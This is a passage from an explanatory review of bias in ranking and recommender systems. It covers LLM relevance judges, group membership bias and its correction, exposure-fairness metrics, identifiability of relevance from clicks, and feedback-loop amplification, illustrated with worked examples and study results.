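Consistency also makes a judge easier to test. Krieg and colleagues' experiment with human raters was too small to detect a modest gender bias, but Microsoft could run thousands of counterfactual pairs through its judges. Software can also search for biases nobody has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to alter answers in various ways and checked whether a second model then judged them less accurately. It found 48 biases in a very small model and 19 in a larger one from the same family. It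 counts any increase in errors as a bias, so some of these may be noise.

The same consistency makes an undetected bias more harmful. If one of a hundred raters thinks engineering is for men, the other 99 can dilute the effect on the labels. If Apple's judge had that bias, it could skew millions of labels and the ranker trained on them. Human raters have less of an advantage when they share a stereotype.

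Adding a second LLM judge may not help much either. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), language models that graded essays almost always agreed with each other more than with human graders. If this is also true of relevance labels, two models could agree on a label because they make the same mistake.

None of these studies gave people and an LLM judge the same counterfactual pairs, which would be the fairest way to compare their bias. Krieg and colleagues' Grep-BiasIR dataset would suit this test well. At the speed of Pinterest's judge, a model could grade all of the dataset's 708 documents in under ten seconds, though a human test large enough to detect a modest difference would take much longer.

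## How does a biased label change the ranking, and can the bias be removed?

Clicks, ratings, hires and relevance grades can all undervalue a group, and a ranking model that learns from them has no independent standard for correcting them. How much this harms the ranking depends on how large the bias is and which items it affects. Vardasbi and colleagues analyzed this effect for a simple form of group membership bias and proposed a way to correct it.

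### One number for the bias

Their model extends the examination hypothesis. Once a user has examined an item,

P(attractive) = β × P(relevant)

where β depends on the item's group. It equals 1 for the unaffected group and is lower for the affected group. With a β of 0.6, the affected group's items lose a random 40% of the clicks they deserve.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) used the same kind of discount to study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the discount to rankings and to people who belong to more than one affected group, whose discounts are multiplied together. For example, if β is 0.8 for women and 0.7 for Black candidates, it is 0.56 for Black women.

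This model uses the same β for all users, so it leaves out favouritism towards one's own group, where the discount depends on the user as well as the item. Agan and colleagues looked for this kind of favouritism on Facebook.

Suppose four people apply for a job. S1 and S2 belong to group S, and C1 and C2 belong to group C. Employers discount group C by a β of 0.6. The site has plenty of clicks and has already corrected them for position bias.

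| Applicant | True relevance | True rank | Relevance learned from clicks | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 |
| C2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.36 | 4 |
| S2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |

The least suitable applicant, S2, moves from last place to second. NDCG falls only from 1 to about 0.98, because S1 is still on top and the lower positions have similar weights. The effect on exposure is much larger. Group C receives 79% as much exposure as group S in the correct order, but 57% in the learned order.

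### Fair exposure, judged by biased clicks

Both groups in the example have an average relevance of 0.7, so even the correct order gives group C less exposure than its relevance would suggest. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) measures this with the disparate treatment ratio:

DTR = (exposure of C ÷ relevance of C) / (exposure of S ÷ relevance of S)

Exposure and relevance here are group averages. A ratio of 1 means exposure is proportional to relevance, and a ratio below 1 means group C gets too little exposure for its relevance. The ratio is 0.79 for the correct order and 0.57 for the learned one.

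Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that individual items with the same relevance grade should receive the same exposure on average when people repeat a search. A single fixed order can't achieve this, so the system has to vary the order.

Expected exposure loss measures how far a system falls short of this ideal. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) defines system exposure as the average exposure an item actually gets, and target exposure as the average it would get under an ideal policy. The loss is the sum, across items, of the squared difference between the two, so 0 is the best score. If we count everyone with a relevance of at least 0.5 as relevant, all four applicants are relevant and each has a target exposure of 0.64, a quarter of the total position weight. A site could reach this target by shuffling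 the four for every employer.

Both measures depend on each item's relevance, which a platform usually estimates from its labels. Group C's average relevance is 0.42 when estimated from clicks, rather than 0.7. With this estimate, the learned order has a disparate treatment ratio of 0.95, which is close to perfect, while the correct order has a ratio of 1.32 and seems to favour group C.

The same thing happens with expected exposure loss. Only S1 and S2 now pass the threshold of 0.5, so their target rises to 0.82 each and the target for C1 and C2 falls to 0.47. A site that shuffles S1 and S2 in the top two places, and C1 and C2 below them, calculates its loss as 0, but each member of group C still gets 27% less exposure than they should.

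A ranking can therefore pass either test and still be unfair. Engineers who adjust a ranking to improve its score on such a test may make it worse. In the example, they would replace the correct order with the learned one.

### How the damage grows

Vardasbi and colleagues proved three theorems about this damage. They assumed that every item is either relevant or irrelevant and that, within each group, relevant items attract more users than irrelevant ones do. All three results depend on the share of the affected group's relevant items that still look as attractive as relevant items from the other group.

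Suppose relevant items have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A β of 0.8 moves the affected group's relevant items to between 0.4 and 0.8, and 75% of them stay above 0.5. A β of 0.6 moves them to between 0.3 and 0.6, and only a third stay above 0.5. None stay above 0.5 when β is 0.5 or lower.

According to the theorem on ranking quality, NDCG falls roughly linearly as the share of the affected group's relevant items that still look relevant falls. For the disparate treatment ratio, the group's target exposure relative to the other group's equals the correct value multiplied by this share. If only a third of the group's relevant items still look relevant, a system designed to be fair will aim for a third of the correct ratio.

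For expected exposure loss, the error in the target grows with the logarithm of the ratio of truly relevant items to items that still look relevant. If two groups have three relevant items each, and only one of the affected group's three still looks relevant, that ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. If all six still look relevant, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the target is correct.

The theorems predict the direction of the harm better than its size. With a β of 0.6 and evenly spread scores, they predict that the relative exposure target will fall to 0.33 of its correct value. In the researchers' simulations, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.64 in six of seven tests. The simulations used graded relevance, so the discount only multiplied a group's average relevance by β. The theorems use a cut-off between relevant and irrelevant, which exaggerates the loss because an item that falls just below it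 is treated as entirely irrelevant.

### Giving some clicks more weight

If engineers knew β, they could correct the labels with inverse propensity weighting, which Joachims and colleagues developed for position bias. The method divides each click by the probability that a user examined the item. In the earlier example of two equally good candidates, dividing the top candidate's click rate of 18% by 0.9 and the fourth-place candidate's 6% by 0.3 gives 20% for both. Each click in fourth place counts as 3.3 clicks, which makes up, on average, for the recruiters who never looked that far.

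More data can't replace this correction. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a model trained on raw clicks hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, while a model trained on weighted clicks performed almost as well as one trained on complete relevance labels.

The weights require a good estimate of how often users examine each position. Joachims and colleagues obtained one on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the result at a random position between 1 and 21. They then compared how often users clicked the same article in different positions, since any difference had to come from the position. A ranker they trained on 21 days of weighted clicks significantly outperformed the site's hand-built one.

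The estimates don't have to be perfect. In the simulations, overestimating a small examination probability was fairly safe, but underestimating one could do harm because that gives a few clicks very large weights. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this and accept some remaining bias.

The corrected clicks still favour the right order if users sometimes click irrelevant results by mistake, provided that they are equally likely to click any irrelevant item they examine and equally likely to click any relevant one. Group membership bias breaks this condition, so weighting by position does not remove it.

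To correct for the group as well, engineers would divide clicks on the affected group's items by β. In the four-applicant example, 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6, which restores the correct order.

The difficulty is finding β. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) describes extensions of the method to other features of the results page, such as items that stand out from their neighbours. A site can change where an item appears or what surrounds it and see how users respond, but it can't vary a real applicant's group in the same way, for example by presenting the same person to half its employers as a man and to the other half as a woman. Researchers can run that kind of test on invented profiles by swapping the name.

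### Guessing β from the scores

In place of the missing experiment, Vardasbi and colleagues assume that relevance has the same distribution in both groups. They try many values of β, dividing the affected group's scores by each, and keep the value that makes the two groups' score distributions most alike. They compare the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all score levels, between the shares of the two groups that fall below a given level.

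A simpler version matches only the averages. In the example, the average relevance estimated from clicks is 0.42 for group C and 0.7 for group S, so β is 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.6. This value is correct because the two groups have the same true average relevance.

In most searches, the two groups' true average relevance will differ. Suppose the true averages are 0.7 for group S and 0.5 for group C in one search, and 0.5 and 0.7 in another. If β is 0.6, group C's observed averages are 0.30 and 0.42. Estimating β separately for each search by matching the groups' averages gives 0.43 and 0.84. The correction would then treat the groups as equally relevant in both searches, so a ranking meant to give exposure based on merit would give both groups equal exposure.

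Vardasbi and colleagues avoid this by pooling searches. Across both searches, group S averages 0.6 and group C's observed average is 0.36, which gives the correct β of 0.6. The groups can then differ in any one search, as long as the differences average out across the pool.

Pooling works only with enough searches in each pool. In one test, ranking quality levelled off at about 10 searches per pool when the true β was 0.8, and at about 100 when it was 0.6. With smaller pools, the estimates of β were too low, so the correction raised the affected group's items too far and made the rankings worse than the biased ones.

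### Results with simulated bias

To test the correction, the researchers took datasets with known relevance scores, applied a discount to one group's scores and tried to recover the originals. The discount varied randomly between searches and averaged 0.8 or 0.6. The table shows some results for the 0.6 average. The exposure target is the affected group's relative share, as measured by the disparate treatment ratio, where 1 is correct.

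| Dataset | Groups | Estimated β | NDCG, biased | NDCG, corrected | Exposure target, biased | Exposure target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR web search | Documents, by a numerical feature | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.966 | 0.627 | 0.926 |
| Yahoo web search | Documents, by a numerical feature | 0.626 | 0.885 | 0.988 | 0.641 | 0.941 |
| TREC 2019 academic search | Papers, by how often others cite their authors | 0.634 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.771 | 0.937 |
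| MovieLens | US films and others | 0.612 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0.958 |
| Indian entrance exam | Men and women | 0.547 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.600 | 0.901 |

The correction improved every figure, and it raised NDCG most where the bias had done the most damage. In the MovieLens data, the bias barely affected NDCG but still cut the exposure target by 40%, so checking only ranking quality would not have revealed this effect.

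These results apply to common searches, for which a platform can estimate each item's click rate directly. For rarer searches, the platform has to train a model. A model trained on the Yahoo data reached an NDCG of 0.649 with the original labels, 0.580 with biased ones and 0.645 with corrected ones. On MSLR, the figures were 0.320, 0.265 and 0.309. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the correction recovered less on MSLR because the affected documents were, on average, 2.21 times as relevant as the others, which violates the assumption of equal distributions.

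A larger violation in the other direction can make the method fail. The correction improved ranking quality in 30 of 32 different splits of the Yahoo and MSLR documents. In the two where it failed, the affected group's average relevance was 0.3 times that of the other group.

The bias in all of these tests was artificial. The tests show that the method can undo a discount when it is proportionally the same for every relevant item, as the method assumes, but real users may not be so uniform. For example, an employer might treat outstanding female candidates fairly and undervalue only borderline ones.

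Web search data may also make β unusually easy to find. Relevance in the Yahoo and MSLR collections has only five grades, so the scores form clusters. Dividing by the right β lines up the two groups' clusters even if one group has more relevant documents. This could explain why the MSLR estimate was so close despite the large difference in relevance. Real click rates are less likely to form such clear clusters.

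### When the groups really differ

Of the datasets in the table, only the entrance exam data compare men and women. They also produced the largest errors in β, with estimates of 0.547 for a true value of 0.6 and 0.727 for a true value of 0.8.

The exam scores may explain why both estimates of β were about 91% of the true value. Celis and colleagues, who used the same data, report that men averaged 30.79 points and women 21.24, on an exam with scores from −86 to 424. If we rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1, the women's average is about 92% of the men's. Vardasbi and colleagues used only about half of the students, so the 91% and 92% need not match exactly, but the method seems to have treated the gap in scores as part of the simulated bias. It then raised women's scores about 10% too far.

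Whether this is an error depends on how well the exam scores reflect women's ability. Celis and colleagues point out that fewer girls than boys attend primary school in India and that many have to leave school to work at home or marry, so they expect a woman to do better at university than a man with the same score. If they are right, the scores already understate women's ability and some of the extra correction is justified, although it corrects for a different bias from the one Vardasbi and colleagues simulated.

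The method can't settle this question, because it attributes any overall difference between the groups to bias. Vardasbi and colleagues defend this assumption as the reasonable default when nobody has good reason to expect a difference. That is plausible for job applicants with similar qualifications, but harder to defend if one group has had less access to training, unless the goal is to correct for that disadvantage too.

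The method also requires engineers to pool searches with a similar β before estimating it. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge, such as lists of searches that people associate with one gender. They also found that the correction still helped when half the searches in a pool had a β of about 0.6 and half about 0.8, once the pools were large enough.

However, both of those values disadvantage the same group. In Sühr and colleagues' experiment, employers favoured men for moving jobs and women for event staffing. If a site estimated a single β from both jobs, the biases could cancel out, giving a β close to 1 and leaving both biases in the site's labels.

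Finally, the site has to know which group each item belongs to. Workers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr didn't state their gender or race. The survey method proposed by Agan and colleagues doesn't need this information, but it does need users to report their preferences honestly.

### Correcting the order without β

If β is the same for a whole group, it doesn't change the order within that group. In the example, C1 still ranks above C2, and the only error is in how the two groups are ordered relative to each other. Celis and colleagues use this to correct a ranking without estimating β. For every *k*, they require at least a fixed share of the top *k* places to go to the affected group, and otherwise rank candidates by their biased scores.

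They set that share to the group's proportion of all candidates. If both groups' true relevance follows the same uniform distribution, this rule recovers nearly all of the lost value in a long list, for any β. In the four-applicant example, half of the top *k*, rounded down, must come from group C. The rule produces the order S1, C1, S2, C2, which has an NDCG of 0.996 and puts only the last two applicants in the wrong order. LinkedIn's representative ranking works similarly.

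Celis and colleagues also simulated biased rankings that filled 100 places from 1,000 candidates, whose scores followed the patterns in the entrance exam. With a suitable share, the rule came close to the best possible result, even though men's and women's scores were distributed somewhat differently. It still works only if the groups are roughly equal in relevance, and it can't help if the bias also changes the order within a group. It corrects only the final list, so the labels stay biased.

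Another approach uses differences between the people making the judgments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents a method called BARP, which estimates how strongly each evaluator favours one group and adjusts the ranking accordingly. As the evaluators' average bias increased, other methods became less accurate and gave the two groups increasingly unequal exposure, while BARP was largely unaffected.

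Comparing evaluators can show that one favours men more than another does, but working out which of them is right requires a further assumption. If all evaluators have the same bias, their judgments look the same as they would if the groups really differed.

### What clicks can never identify

Some of these problems would remain with unlimited data. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with four items and two rankings, in which we know every click rate exactly.

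| Position | First ranking | Click rate | Second ranking | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

If all users examine the top position, A has a relevance of 0.9 and B has 0.8. Both lose a fifth of their clicks in second place, so 80% of users must examine that position. C gets twice as many clicks as D in the same position, so it is twice as relevant. But C could have a relevance of 1.0 if 40% of users examine the third position, or 0.5 if 80% do. Both possibilities fit the clicks perfectly, so C could be more relevant than A or less relevant than B. The site would have to show C or D in one of the top two positions to find out.

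*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general test. Each condition that affects whether users see an item, such as its position, is a point on a graph, and two points are connected if the same item has appeared under both conditions. A model can recover relevance from clicks, up to a common scale, only if a path links every pair of points. In Oosterhuis's example, A and B connect positions 1 and 2, C and D connect positions 3 and 4, and nothing connects the two pairs of positions.

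In a simulation with two unconnected sets of positions, three standard methods fitted the clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58 to 0.83. Moving one item to connect the sets raised the correlation to between 0.98 and 1.00. A large collection of real searches also split into unconnected parts, 2,900 in all, when the researchers counted both positions and types of search result as conditions.

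Chen and colleagues' test helps explain why β is so hard to measure, although they did not apply it to social groups. If group membership is one of the conditions, a site can show a woman at different positions but cannot move her into the men's half of the diagram, so no path connects the two halves, however many clicks the site collects.

Engineers have to make some assumption of this kind to connect them, and could assume that a man and a woman with identical recorded qualifications are equally relevant. Hannák and colleagues relied on much the same assumption when they compared workers with similar records, but it fails if the records leave out something that matters. Vardasbi and colleagues' assumption is looser in one respect, since it requires the groups to match only overall, not profile by profile.

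Oosterhuis also proved that inverse propensity weighting and similar methods, which adjust each click separately and then average the results, can give correct estimates only if the click rate is a linear function of relevance. A fixed β meets this condition, but clicks from a recruiter who looks at the whole list and picks one person may not.

If the chance of being picked equals a candidate's relevance divided by the total relevance of everyone on the list, a candidate with a relevance of 0.5 and one equally relevant rival has a 50% chance. Doubling the candidate's relevance to 1.0 raises that chance only to 67%, and no fixed weight can turn such choices back into relevance. Oosterhuis recommends that researchers call methods that correct for bias "debiased" rather than "unbiased".

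### Mixing review counts into the labels

In *Bias Robustness of Genetic Multi-Criteria Sorting versus Learned Rankers under Proxy Skew*, Shevchuk, Pérez Malla and Wissgott (2026) measured how a known amount of label bias affects a model. They used WANDS, a product search dataset in which each product has a relevance grade of 0, 1 or 2. They blended each grade with the product's number of reviews, rescaled to run from 0 to 2, and rounded the result to get a new grade. With a 40% weight on reviews, a perfectly relevant product with the fewest reviews and an irrelevant one with the most both get a 1.

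They trained LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used ranking models, on the contaminated grades and tested them on the original ones.

| Contamination | LightGBM, correlation with reviews | LightGBM, NDCG | XGBoost, correlation with reviews | XGBoost, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.126 | 0.802 | 0.155 | 0.851 |
| 40% | 0.296 | 0.797 | 0.289 | 0.803 |
| 100% | 0.380 | 0.716 | 0.370 | 0.714 |

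Both models learned the contamination. At 40% contamination, LightGBM's rankings followed review counts more than twice as closely as before, yet its NDCG fell by only 0.005; XGBoost's fell by more. As in the four-applicant example, a large shift in who benefits can have little effect on ranking quality. The experiment used only 50 searches, so small differences in these figures may be noise. The paper also reports a slope of 0.58 to 0.65 for the rise in correlation on WANDS and another dataset, but the WANDS figures above imply only about 0.25.

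The models relied on review counts even when the labels were clean. A separate test used the original grades and included the review count as an input. Review counts had a correlation of only about 0.25 with relevance, but 0.59 with LightGBM's rankings and 0.79 with XGBoost's. A ranking that closely follows a signal such as review count therefore does not prove that the labels were biased.

Shevchuk and colleagues propose sorting products by criteria that people choose in advance, without training on labels, so contaminated labels can't affect the rankings. The method scored slightly lower on WANDS, with an NDCG of 0.771 for the best version, and a plain weighted sum of the criteria often did about as well. Two of the three researchers work for danube.ai, whose sorting engine uses this approach.

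The researchers explicitly leave fairness towards protected groups out of the experiment's scope. Review counts can differ by group, as Hannák and colleagues found on Fiverr, but nobody tested whether a model would absorb a racial or gender bias to the same degree. Avoiding labels wouldn't necessarily avoid such a bias either. One of the criteria chosen for WANDS was the customer rating, which could carry customers' bias directly into the results on a site that ranks workers.

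## Do recommenders copy, weaken or amplify bias in their feedback?

In Shevchuk and colleagues' experiment, ranking models followed products' review counts more closely than the relevance grades did. A recommender can likewise amplify a group disparity in its feedback, making it larger in the output than in the training labels. It can also copy the disparity unchanged or weaken it. Researchers have found all three outcomes, sometimes with the same algorithm and data.

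### How gender gets into a model without a gender field

Collaborative filtering can learn a pattern linked to gender even if its data don't include gender, because people of the same gender often share some habits. Suppose a podcast app has 100 users who mostly play true crime and 100 who mostly play sport. Matrix factorisation assigns several numbers to each user and podcast, and one of them will probably separate the two audiences, with +1 for true crime and −1 for sport. If 80 of the true-crime fans and 20 of the sports fans are women, and the rest are men, guessing that every +1 user is a woman and every −1 user is a man will be right 80% of the time.

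The number then affects podcasts that have nothing to do with crime or sport. Suppose a new investing podcast advertises during a match and gets its first plays mainly from sports fans. Training gives it a negative number too, so the app recommends it less to true-crime fans. A woman who follows sport will still see it, but women as a group will see it less often than men, even if they would enjoy it just as much.

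In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation* (2023), Beattie, Corpus and colleagues at Spotify looked for this kind of pattern, which they call attribute association bias, in a real podcast recommender. It occurs when a model's vectors, or lists of numbers, capture a sensitive attribute such as gender. They studied a neural network that selects a pool of podcasts for each user, which later stages rank. They trained it once with users' gender as an input and once without, then compared the vectors of 9,500 women, 9,500 men and 31,181 English-language podcasts.

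They scored each podcast as its average cosine similarity to the women's vectors minus its average similarity to the men's. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A podcast with averages of 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men would score 0.10, which indicates an association with women. The team compared true crime, which has mostly female listeners on Spotify, with sport, which has mostly male ones.

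| Measure | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between true-crime and sports podcasts, summed scores | 612 | 481 |
| The same gap, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Accuracy of guessing gender from a user's vector | 99.3% | about 82% |
| Accuracy of guessing gender from the vectors of a user's top three podcasts | 83.2% | 82.9% |

Removing gender reduced the summed gap by 22%, but the gap hardly changed relative to the spread of the scores. The users' vectors revealed less about gender than before, though guesses of gender based on them were still far more accurate than the 50% expected by chance. The podcasts' vectors revealed almost as much about gender as before, because the model had learned them from who listened to what.

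The summed scores were −521 for sports podcasts (associated with men) and 91 for true-crime podcasts (associated with women). Beattie and colleagues interpret this as a much stronger association for sports, but much of the difference probably comes from there being more sports podcasts, because a sum grows with the number of podcasts in a genre. On a similar measure that averages across podcasts, the scores were −0.234 and 0.138.

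Some of this association is accurate. If women listen to more true crime, a model that predicts listening well has to learn some version of that pattern. The study didn't compare the gap in the vectors with the gap in listening, so it doesn't show whether the recommender amplified the gap. A more practical concern is that companies reuse vectors in other models. A team that leaves gender out of its own model could reintroduce it by using the podcast vectors.

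### Comparing what people chose with what they were offered

To measure amplification, researchers have to compare a group's choices with the recommendations it then receives. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, a 2019 workshop paper, define a preference ratio for this purpose:

preference ratio = the group's choices in a category ÷ all of the group's choices

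They calculate it for users' choices (the input) and again for the recommendations (the output). Bias disparity is the relative change:

bias disparity = (output ratio − input ratio) ÷ input ratio

Suppose 60% of the films that women choose on a site are romances, but 75% of the films the site recommends to them are. The bias disparity is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, so the recommender has amplified the preference by a quarter. A value of 0 would mean it had copied the preference, and a negative value would mean it had weakened it. The same 15-point shift reduces the share of other films from 40% to 25%, a disparity of −0.375, so the size of the disparity depends on which category is measured.

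Tsintzou and colleagues tested a simple recommender that finds the users whose choices are most similar to a given user's and recommends what they chose. They simulated 1,000 users. Half preferred one category of items and half preferred the other, with equal strength. When up to 60% of each group's choices came from its favourite category, the recommender copied or weakened the preference, because a user's closest matches came from both groups. Above 60%, it amplified the preference sharply. At about 80%, it recommended almost nothing outside the favourite category.

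The full set of items the system could have recommended was much less one-sided than the ten it ranked highest. Most of the amplification therefore came from ranking, which fits Agan and colleagues' argument that ranking can turn small differences in predictions into large gaps.

A recommender's effect on one group's preference also depends on the other users. When two groups each made 70% of their choices in their favourite category, the recommender weakened the preference of a group with 30% of the users or fewer, because the larger group's choices dominated. In another test, one group had no preference. The recommender favoured the other group's favourite category in its recommendations to that group, and amplified the other group's preference more than when the two groups had opposite preferences.

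The results were similar with real ratings from MovieLens. Tsintzou and colleagues selected 981 men and 278 women who had rated many action films and romances. In the table, a value of 1 means a genre appears as often as it would if films were picked at random.

| Group and genre | In users' choices | In recommendations | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, action | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Men, romance | 0.58 | 0.28 | −0.51 |
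| Women, action | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| Women, romance | 1.03 | 0.85 | −0.17 |

The same recommender amplified men's preference for action and reversed women's slight preference for romance. When the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of men and women, women's shift towards action fell from 0.17 to 0.11. They concluded that the unequal numbers did not explain the changes, but the drop suggests they may explain part of them. The rest fits the simulation, in which a group with little preference of its own took on the other group's preference.

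### The same readers, different algorithms

Those experiments used a single algorithm. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) compared several, using book data from Amazon, BookCrossing and GoodReads. They took authors' gender from library records, which list only men, women and unknown, and could not find it for most Amazon and GoodReads books. The figures here come from the study's 2019 preprint.

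Women wrote 22.7% of the books with a known author gender in the Library of Congress. Readers' choices among such books were more balanced, with books by women receiving 38.9% of ratings on Amazon and 48.2% of additions to GoodReads users' shelves. The share of books by women in a user's profile varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 to 32 percentage points among 1,000 sampled users per dataset.

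Each algorithm then recommended 50 books to each user. User-based filtering suggests what similar readers chose, and item-based filtering suggests books that share many readers with those the user has read. ALS is a form of matrix factorisation, and BPR learns from pairs of chosen and unchosen books. The researchers trained on explicit feedback, using the rating values, and on implicit feedback, counting every recorded book as a positive example whatever its rating. The table shows the average percentage of women among authors whose gender is known.

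| Data | User profiles | User-based | Item-based | ALS | BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, implicit | 39.4 | 40.1 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| Amazon, explicit | 39.4 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 38.0 | – |
| BookCrossing, implicit | 41.0 | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| BookCrossing, explicit | 41.2 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 28.6 | – |
| GoodReads, implicit | 44.8 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| GoodReads, explicit | 45.3 | 36.4 | 40.0 | – | – |

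With implicit feedback, the average recommendation list stayed within five points of the average profile. The direction of the change depended on both the algorithm and the data. For example, item-based filtering recommended more women authors than readers had chosen on BookCrossing and GoodReads, but fewer on Amazon.

Ekstrand and Kluver also estimated how closely each user's recommendations followed that user's profile, since averages can match even when individual readers' recommendations differ from their profiles. They used a slope on a log-odds scale, where 1 means full copying and 0 means that the profile makes no difference. Most models trained on implicit feedback had slopes above 0.5. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall lean towards men or women, a reader whose books are 80% by women would get recommendations that are 67% by women. The models trained on ratings had smaller slopes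 and leaned towards men, so a reader with a balanced profile would get more books by men than by women.

The strongest exaggeration in the table, 28.6% women authors against 41.2% in the profiles, came from an ALS model that had failed to learn readers' tastes. Its 50,000 recommendations included only 69 different books, so nearly everyone got the same list, and the share of women depended on which books those were. The researchers therefore left the model out of their analysis of individual users, although their discussion still cites matrix factorisation's strong bias towards male authors.

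Poor accuracy may also explain some of the other results for explicit feedback. To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one book from each test user's profile and averaged 1 divided by the rank the recommender gave it. User-based filtering on GoodReads scored 0.106 with implicit feedback and less than 0.0001 with ratings. A company would be unlikely to use the model trained on ratings. The results therefore don't show that star ratings carry more bias against female authors than other feedback.

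These results also don't show what share of recommended authors should be women. A reader who prefers male authors may be prejudiced or may like a genre in which most authors are men. Ekstrand and Kluver make no claim about the correct balance, but they found that changing it reduced accuracy only slightly. With implicit feedback, reordering each list to match the balance in the user's own profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.2%. Aiming for equal numbers of men and women reduced it by 1.7% to 8.0%.

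Recommenders built on language models can show a gender pattern without learning it from a site's users. In He's test, language models choosing academic references tended to favour the more common gender, which resembles amplification. They also preferred male names, and that preference must have come from earlier training because the researcher had made up the names. A site that adopted such a model could therefore introduce a bias its own users do not have.

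### What happens when the model learns from its own effects

The comparisons so far cover only one round of the feedback loop. Suppose the women on our film site have made 900 choices, 60% of them romances, and make their next 100 choices from recommendations that are 75% romances. If they are equally likely to accept any recommended film, romances will rise to (540 + 75) ÷ 1,000 = 61.5% of their record. If the next model amplifies this preference again, the share will keep rising.

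*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for popularity. If *D* is the number of old ratings, *K* the number of new ones, and θ how much more popular the recommended items are than those already rated, then each round raises the average popularity of rated items by *K*θ ÷ (*D* + *K*). This result depends on θ staying positive. If a recommender weakens a pattern instead, the pattern fades by the same arithmetic.

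Tsintzou and colleagues ran a simulated recommender for five rounds, with users accepting about seven of every ten recommendations. Groups that started with 60% of their choices in one category stayed near 60%, while weaker preferences shrank and stronger ones grew.

Mansoury and colleagues started with a million real MovieLens ratings, three quarters of them by men, and simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and feedback with three algorithms. All three came to recommend more popular films on average. The genres in men's and women's profiles also became more alike. Women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, and changed more than men's did.

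The loop therefore amplified popularity bias but weakened the difference between men and women. This can still harm women, because the altered profiles give a model less information about what they want. However, the simulated users chose films by their position in the list, regardless of whether they would have liked them. Real users can ignore a bad suggestion, so their profiles would probably drift less. Mansoury and colleagues attribute the larger effect on women to the smaller number of women in the data, but they did not test groups of equal size.

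*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated 100 users with their own preferences. Each user chose items based on both how much they expected to enjoy them and how high the items were listed. The researchers then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. For example, if two users choose ten items each and have five in common, they share 5 of 15 distinct items, an overlap of 0.33.

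When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level that perfect recommendations would produce. When they retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the system tended to have more overlap with the users most like them. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, but their simulation had no demographic groups. Chen and colleagues' survey of recommender bias cites other simulations in which the feedback loop makes popular items more popular and unpopular items less popular.

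### Fair suggestions, unequal networks

A site could try to stop the loop by making each list of recommendations fair. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, tested this by simulating a system that suggests people to connect with, as social networks do. It had 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group. The chance that two members connected depended on the size of the viewer's network, how many connections they shared and how similar they were. The system didn't use group membership, but majority members started with 30% more connections on average.

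After 2,500 steps without any fairness rule, the majority's lead in network size had doubled to 60%. The researchers then tried two rules. The first gave both groups the same average exposure. It cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership, but only slowed the growth of the gap in network size. The second equalised the expected number of new connections per recommended member and slowed that growth a little more. Compared with no rule, minority members gained an average of 2.1 extra connections under the first rule and 2.6 under the second.

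Both rules control who appears in the suggestions, but not who looks at them. Majority members had larger networks, so they used the suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw. Under the second rule, majority members made up 65.4% of the recommended people who gained a connection, almost exactly their share of the membership, but 68.7% when the people at both ends of each new connection are counted.

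Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler model mathematically. New members join one at a time, and each receives suggestions until one leads to a connection. Without a rule, the model suggests people in proportion to how many connections they have. Suppose 35% of members belong to the minority, and everyone accepts 70% of suggestions from their own group and 30% from the other. The minority's share of connections eventually settles at about 32.2% without a rule and 33.3% with an equal-exposure rule. The rule closes less than half of the gap to 35% because majority members still prefer to connect with each other.

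A feedback loop can also reinforce a correction. In simulations of music recommendation that Akpinar and colleagues review, correcting gender unfairness led the recommender to produce fairer lists on its own over time.

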